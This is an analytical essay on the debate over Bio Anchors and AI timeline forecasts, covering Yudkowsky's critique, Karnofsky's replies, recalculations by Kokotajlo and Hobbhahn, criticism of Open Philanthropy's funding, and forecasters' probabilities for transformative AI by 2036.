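Eliezer Yudkowsky thought AI would arrive sooner than Open Philanthropy expected. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, and had been arguing about the date of human-level AI since his teens. In December 2021, three months after Karnofsky's estimate, Yudkowsky published *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, a long imaginary dialogue with past forecasters and a character called OpenPhil. In it he criticized Bio Anchors, the forecast that Karnofsky relied on most.

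### Brains as a guide to machines

In 1988, Moravec estimated that a brain performs about 10¹³ operations per second and predicted that supercomputers would match it by about 2010, bringing human-level AI. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008 without bringing human-level AI. Someone who knows modern AI will say that Moravec counted the computation needed to run a mind but left out the far larger amount needed to train one, a mistake that Bio Anchors corrects.

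Yudkowsky thought there was a deeper problem. In his view, the date of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know about building minds, and how much computing power people with that knowledge would need to build one. Moravec could graph the available computing power, but nobody could graph the knowledge, and almost nothing was known about the computing power needed. The brain shows only how much evolution needed, and evolution's methods are very unlike an engineer's.

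Yudkowsky objected to using the brain to estimate how much computation AI would need, and his best illustration was electricity. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody expects a computer to become intelligent once it has a 20-watt supply, because brains and chips use energy so differently. Yudkowsky argued that they use computation just as differently, and that comparing their computation seems more sensible only because we know less about how either uses it.

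Karnofsky answered that he would take a forecast based on watts seriously if the evidence for it were as good as the evidence for one based on computation. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power, show insect-like abilities at roughly an insect's consumption, and begin to recognise speech and see as it approached a brain's. He thought this pattern held for computation but not for power. The evidence from insects is thin, however, as the attempt to compare AI with honeybees showed.

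Alexander's *Biological Anchors* illustrated Yudkowsky's objection with a parody. A Victorian scientist wants to know when people will build spaceships. Because the Moon travels through space, he calculates when a ship will be as big as the Moon. The largest ship of 1858 is about 200 metres long and ships double in length roughly every 18 years, so he predicts that it will take 10.8 doublings, until 2052, the year of Cotra's median. He has extrapolated ship length, which is easy to measure, when he needed to know about rockets.

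Alexander also gave the best reply to his own joke when he pointed out that computation can substitute for understanding in AI, while length can't in rocketry. With enough computation, people with no idea how to design a mind could rerun evolution until one appeared. Learning how to design one reduces the computation they need, and Cotra's model includes a trend for this reduction.

### Methods nobody has invented yet

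Yudkowsky did not believe that a smooth trend could represent new ideas. He extended Cotra's trend for algorithmic progress back to 2006 and found that it implied the methods of 2021 were about 50 times as efficient as those of 2006. If so, 50 times the computation should have been enough to reproduce the AI of 2021 with 2006 techniques, which he thought was obviously false. Researchers in 2006 could hardly train a network more than a few layers deep. In 2007 the leading entry in the Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict film ratings, averaged the results of 107 separate models. Its makers had no standard way to get a better model by putting that much computation into a single one.

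He therefore expected the first AGI to come from a method Cotra had not imagined, at least if it took until 2040. Researchers look for methods that need less computing power, and three decades is long enough to find several. He also doubted that the known method would work at all. He suspected that GPT-3's design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving at about the level people then expected of GPT-4.

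In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, published on 23 December 2021, Karnofsky argued that Bio Anchors does not assume that deep learning will produce transformative AI, and only estimates when somebody could afford one brute-force way to build it. He thought something fairly close to GPT-3's design, with decades of further work, was a strong candidate for producing transformative AI. He also saw little reason to be confident that a new method would dominate by 2040, since neural networks had produced most of the previous decade's breakthroughs, and AI researchers may have changed methods more often before 2012 because they were making less progress.

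In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Carl Shulman, a researcher with links to both Open Philanthropy and MIRI, argued that computation was the better guide to progress because it had grown by many orders of magnitude while the number of researchers had grown by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy asked whether any amount of computation would let an ELIZA-style chatbot, which follows hand-written rules, compete with GPT-3. Mark Xu proposed an answer to both. He suggested that each method improves with more computation up to some point and then hardly improves, and that new methods mainly raise that point. If researchers usually find the next method soon after they have enough computation to use it, progress will follow computation even though the old methods could never have produced that progress.

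Under Xu's model, Yudkowsky could be right about the Netflix Prize and still be wrong about forecasting. The model holds only if researchers keep finding the next method on time, which nobody could guarantee in 2021.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander judged in February 2026 that no radical shift of the kind Yudkowsky predicted had occurred. He thought the largest change, which came around 2024 when developers began letting models reason at length before answering, was too small to count. One critic of the essay disagreed, estimating that GPT-5 used at most about ten times as much training computation as GPT-4, whereas earlier generations had each used about a hundred times as much as the last. The critic concluded that much of the recent progress must have come from something Cotra did not measure. A commenter replied that long reasoning soon costs more than hiring a person,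 so it can't replace the many orders of magnitude of computation added in training.

The record favours Karnofsky on this point. Today's leading models still descend from GPT-3 and far exceed what people expected of GPT-4. This isn't a clean test of Yudkowsky's guess, though, because developers have also added new kinds of training and longer reasoning.

The same critic attacked Alexander's remark that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, comparing it to an economist forecasting growth by averaging two scenarios, the Second Coming and a gift of alien technology. The average may look sensible, but nobody should trust the economist. The complaint is fair for Cotra's evolution anchor, which consists mostly of computation by nematode worms, but that anchor contributes nothing to her figure for 2036. Dropping it and sharing out its 10% weight among the other possibilities would raise that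 figure from 18% to 20%.

### Does the error have a direction?

In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the OpenPhil character asks how Yudkowsky could know that the Bio Anchors dates were too late if the method was uninformative. The character suggests that deep learning may be unable to produce AGI, and that the approach that can may need even more computation. Yudkowsky conceded that there was "some justice to that" and separated two claims. He held that the method was worthless for timing AGI, and he thought the dates were too late because of his own view of AI.

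Only the second claim implies that the estimate was too low. A reader who accepts only the first should discard Bio Anchors, which leaves the survey's 20% and Davidson's 8%. Those average 14%, so the published claim of more than ten percent would still hold.

He did offer an argument for the second claim, though he described it as a way to help people who insisted on biological comparisons to make slightly better ones. In 1960, someone with unlimited computation but little knowledge would have had to imitate evolution, which would have taken about 10⁴³ operations. By 2020, deep learning had reduced that requirement by about ten orders of magnitude. The lower limit in such comparisons is the computation of a single brain, and the requirement should continue to fall towards it as knowledge accumulates.

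The argument makes it likely that the requirement will fall, which Cotra already assumed, but it doesn't show how fast. Yudkowsky warned against judging the speed by intuition. He would not name a year, and admitted only that his behaviour implied a median "well before 2050". Even a median of 2040 would be compatible with a probability below 50% by 2036.

He also pointed out that Cotra's median was thirty years away, as forecasts of AI always seem to be, and called this pattern Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt. Muehlhauser had noticed something similar in 2016. Matthew Barnett, one of Cotra's earlier critics, fitted a line to past predictions, which implied that a forecast made in 2020 would put AI more than thirty years away. Leaving out predictions later than 2100 gave a median of 25 years. Cotra's 32 years is therefore typical, but not a suspiciously exact match. Karnofsky added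 that his own median was forty years away, and that several people he knew had read the same report and settled on fifteen or less.

Karnofsky wrote that his case against earlier dates rested mostly on a lack of strong arguments for them, plus the burden of proof. He did not think Bio Anchors should change the minds of people who expected AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology. He saw it as a tool for persuading people who assumed that AI was "nowhere close to happening". By that standard even Moravec had done well, since his 1988 prediction of AI between 2010 and 2020 was closer to Karnofsky's own median of 2060 than the common assumption was.

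In Yudkowsky's dialogue, a character named Humbali insists that anyone unsure of an early date should move towards a later one, because a wider spread of dates is humbler. Yudkowsky replies that a forecaster with a median of 50,000 years from now has a very wide spread, but is also about 99% sure that AGI won't arrive in the next thousand years, which is not humble. He says that Open Philanthropy did not argue like Humbali. But his example does apply to anyone who thinks a low probability for 2036 needs no defence, because giving transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving by then means being 90% confident that it won't.

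In 2022 Alexander was lukewarm towards both sides. He found the comparisons between natural and human designs somewhat reassuring and Shulman's account of progress persuasive. Of Cotra's report he wrote, "I do not make an update of literally zero upon reading it", and her dates were close to those he already believed. Yudkowsky had given him only the answer "EARLY", with no method he could inspect, and he could think of little he would do differently if he believed it.

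Four years later, Alexander gave Yudkowsky more credit. Yudkowsky had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed early or, if it needed until the 2050s, someone would find a better method first. Alexander thought the first was happening, so Yudkowsky had been right to expect AI sooner than Cotra did, though the new method he emphasised had not arrived.

### Less computation than Cotra thought

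Other critics accepted Cotra's framework but changed the numbers. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, called her report the best thing anyone had written on the subject, but thought she had greatly overestimated the computation required. To isolate the disagreement, Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that every computer became a trillion times faster in 2016, and that DeepMind and OpenAI then trained their systems of 2019 and 2020 with 10³⁵ operations instead of 10²³. He asked how likely it was that somebody in this scenario would build transformative AI within five years.

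An informal poll of readers suggested that hardly anyone put the chance below 80%, though Kokotajlo later met a few people who did. One reason for doubt was that language models might stop improving steadily with size. Cotra's own weights imply a chance of about 50%, because the medians of her lifetime, short-horizon and genome anchors are far below 10³⁵, the median of her medium-horizon anchor is slightly below it, and the medians of the other two are far above it.

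This difference greatly affects the probability for 2036. On Cotra's trends, the largest training run that year would be as useful as one of 10³¹ to 10³² operations with 2020 algorithms, which covers eight or nine of the fairy's twelve orders of magnitude. If a reader gives an 80% chance that all twelve are enough and spreads it evenly over them, the chance by 2036 is 53 to 60%, with Cotra's forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms unchanged. The even spread is a simplification, but the calculation shows that a reader could accept most of Bio Anchors and still go above Karnofsky's upper limit of 50%.

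Kokotajlo later recalled that when he entered his own values into Cotra's spreadsheet, he got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked why, if the same model could give 2030 or 2050, people shouldn't admit that the intuition came first and the settings afterwards. Kokotajlo answered that working through the model had changed his intuitions, but he agreed that people often fit models to what they already believe.

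Hobbhahn made a similar recalculation in 2022. He assumed that a transformative model would need about a third as much computation as a brain, where Cotra had assumed ten times as much. He also gave less weight to the evolution and genome anchors, and assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every 1.3 to 1.6 years. Computing prices fell slightly more slowly in his version than in Cotra's.

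| Hobbhahn's version | 10% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive settings | Before 2025 | 2032 |
| Best guess for the model | 2025 | 2036 |
| His overall view | 2028 | 2041 |

The middle row gives a 50% chance by 2036, the top of Karnofsky's range. But that date is when somebody could afford the training run, and Hobbhahn added up to four more years for developers to build the model and for it to affect the economy. His overall view also allowed for wars, pandemics and other surprises. A straight line between the two dates in that view gives about 35% by 2036, the same figure Cotra reached in August 2022. By December 2023 Hobbhahn had moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

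### What Open Philanthropy believed and what it funded

On 20 December 2025, Yudkowsky returned to the argument in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, this time criticising the organisation. He accused Open Philanthropy and effective altruists at Oxford of reaching bad forecasts by invalid reasoning, letting those forecasts determine funding, and promoting them "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example was Cotra's median of 2050. He recalled staff telling him in person that MIRI's chances of a grant would depend on the view represented by her report and by a Carlsmith report that put the risk of an AI catastrophe at about 5%.

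He asked for evidence that people who expected transformative AI sooner had controlled substantial funding, or that the organisation had put its reputation behind them. He would count only opinions from before ChatGPT's release. After that, he argued, nobody risked contempt by expecting AI soon, so later opinions were not evidence of how the organisation had formed its earlier ones.

He refused to accept "10% AGI probability by 2036" as a defence, and thought that such statements had done harm. He compared them to a speech on a sinking steamship. A few passengers have begun to listen to the person shouting about lifeboats when an expert in a much more expensive suit stands up and announces a 10% chance that the ship will take on enough water to sink as early as next week. The announcement sounds like a warning, but it makes the person shouting look hysterical.

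Whether the speech does harm depends on what the passengers already believed. Those heading for the lifeboats might sit down again. But most people in 2021 thought transformative AI was far off, and for them a ten percent chance within fifteen years was alarming. Karnofsky was writing for these people. The analogy also assumes that the ship is sinking and that somebody on board can tell, which is the point in dispute.

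In 2017, three years before Cotra finished her draft, the philosopher Toby Ord asked well-known staff at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing one another's. He reported in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post that their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, which was also Ord's own median. Six of the eight people therefore gave AGI at least an even chance by 2036. This was a small group at one institute, but it was one of the groups Yudkowsky had accused.

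William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher, recalled that close advisers to Open Philanthropy expected at the time that AI would arrive within ten to twenty years, and that people around the organisation generally expected it sooner than Cotra had forecast in her report. He thought his own views had been wrong.

Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 hosted by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. The hosts said they wanted to take early dates seriously but insisted on confidentiality, because they feared others would conclude that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. This supports MacAskill's account of what people believed. It also partly supports Yudkowsky, because outsiders saw the median of 2050 and did not hear the advisers.

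A commenter familiar with the organisation wrote that many of its staff had expected AI within thirty years, put the risk of disaster above 10%, and thought that work aimed at early, dangerous AI was more likely to make a difference. The commenter had the impression that most of the organisation's spending on AI safety had gone to such work. If so, Yudkowsky's central charge is wrong, because late dates did not determine how the money was spent. But the commenter was unsure how to measure this, and a sympathetic person's impression is weaker evidence than a breakdown of grants would be. The grants are the best evidence of the view the organisation acted on, even if it had no official view of the date.

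Davidson's later model of AI progress moved Cotra's median a decade earlier, and contributors to the model defended the timing of its publication. Open Philanthropy published it two months after ChatGPT appeared, but one contributor said Davidson had had the basic model in a spreadsheet since at least December 2021. The year in between was spent on new features, feedback and checks.

Yudkowsky also complained about the essay contest that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had entered. He said Open Philanthropy had invited people to change its mind about AI, then given all the prize money to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk. He thought this was predictable from an institution that wanted to seem daring without being so. He suspected that the superforecasters, too, had sensed which kind of disagreement would be welcome. One reply was that the superforecasters had predicted far lower training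 costs than Cotra did, whereas forecasters trying to please the funder would have predicted much higher ones. This is a fairly good answer to the suspicion about the forecasters, but it doesn't address the complaint about the contest. If all the prizes did go to essays arguing for later dates or lower risk, either the judges preferred reassuring conclusions or the better entries happened to be reassuring.

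Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who had disagreed with parts of the reports, still saw them as earnest attempts to reason in public, which let others engage with the details. Yudkowsky granted that the staff were earnest but thought they had failed to notice how hard it is to keep friends and funders from shaping such beliefs.

Barnett denied that events had refuted Bio Anchors. Cotra had defined transformative AI as AI that speeds up economic growth tenfold, and by that definition he still considered a median of around 2050 reasonable. His own median was around 2045. Much of the disagreement about whether Cotra was badly wrong comes from readers who remember her date but not how she defined transformative AI.

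### Forecasts for 2036 in late 2026

Ord points out in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that before ChatGPT, ten to twenty years was considered a short time to wait for AGI, but many people who now expect that long a wait are considered sceptics. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the average expected wait fell from about fifty years to about five over a five-year period.

Kokotajlo now works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is best known as a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. He forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Forethought divides his probabilities by American presidential term: 28% for the current term, 35% for the next and 13% for the one after, which ends in January 2037. These add up to 76% by the end of 2036. His median is 2030, but he gives a 10% chance that such AI will not arrive until after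 2050.

Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that is doubling the pace of science and technology. His 80% range is from three years to a hundred, and he sees about a one-in-five chance of such AI within five years. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, gave 2045 as his median for the full automation of remote work.

In *My AI Opinions* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. He gave it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He mostly deferred to the AI Futures Project, using its later estimates rather than Kokotajlo's, so his agreement with the group is not independent support. He also expected a delay between AI that could do these jobs and AI that does even half of them, and gave a 50% chance that the delay would last ten years or more.

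The last column of the table takes straight lines between published dates for Alexander and Ord, and adds up the presidential terms for Kokotajlo.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2030 | 76% |
| Alexander | Could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | About 55% |
| Ord | Could take over if misaligned; doubles the pace of science | 2038 | About 41% |
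| Erdil | Automates all remote work | 2045 | Below 50% |
| Barnett | Speeds up economic growth tenfold | About 2045 | Below 50% |

Ord's milestone is probably the closest to Karnofsky's, because it includes both faster science and an effect on the whole world. Alexander's and Kokotajlo's milestones are about what AI could do, whether or not anyone has put it to use.

Amodei, whose advice helped to produce the original ten percent, has since made a stronger prediction than any of them. In early 2025, as head of Anthropic, he said that AI systems resembling a country of highly intelligent people would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". Cotra moved her median forecast to 2040 in 2022, and Alexander assumed this February that she had since moved it earlier. Karnofsky's comment in the December 2025 discussion described what he had believed in 2021.

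Most of these forecasts predate METR's latest measurements. In November 2026, METR reported that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, was doubling about every 3.6 months. It had been about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models had since reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At that pace, models would reach a month of full-time work in about ten months and a year of it in under two years. The trend may not last that long, and it comes largely from software tasks, many of which are easier to check than a scientific discovery. Still, the figures make it harder to argue that research tasks are too long for AI to learn by 2036, though they don't give a probability of transformative AI by then.

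Karnofsky's upper limit of 50% still has defenders as a forecast, since Ord, Erdil and Barnett all give their own milestones a lower probability by 2036. But Karnofsky used it as the highest probability he could sympathise with, and that is much harder to defend when Kokotajlo and Alexander, who both took Cotra's work seriously, give higher probabilities.
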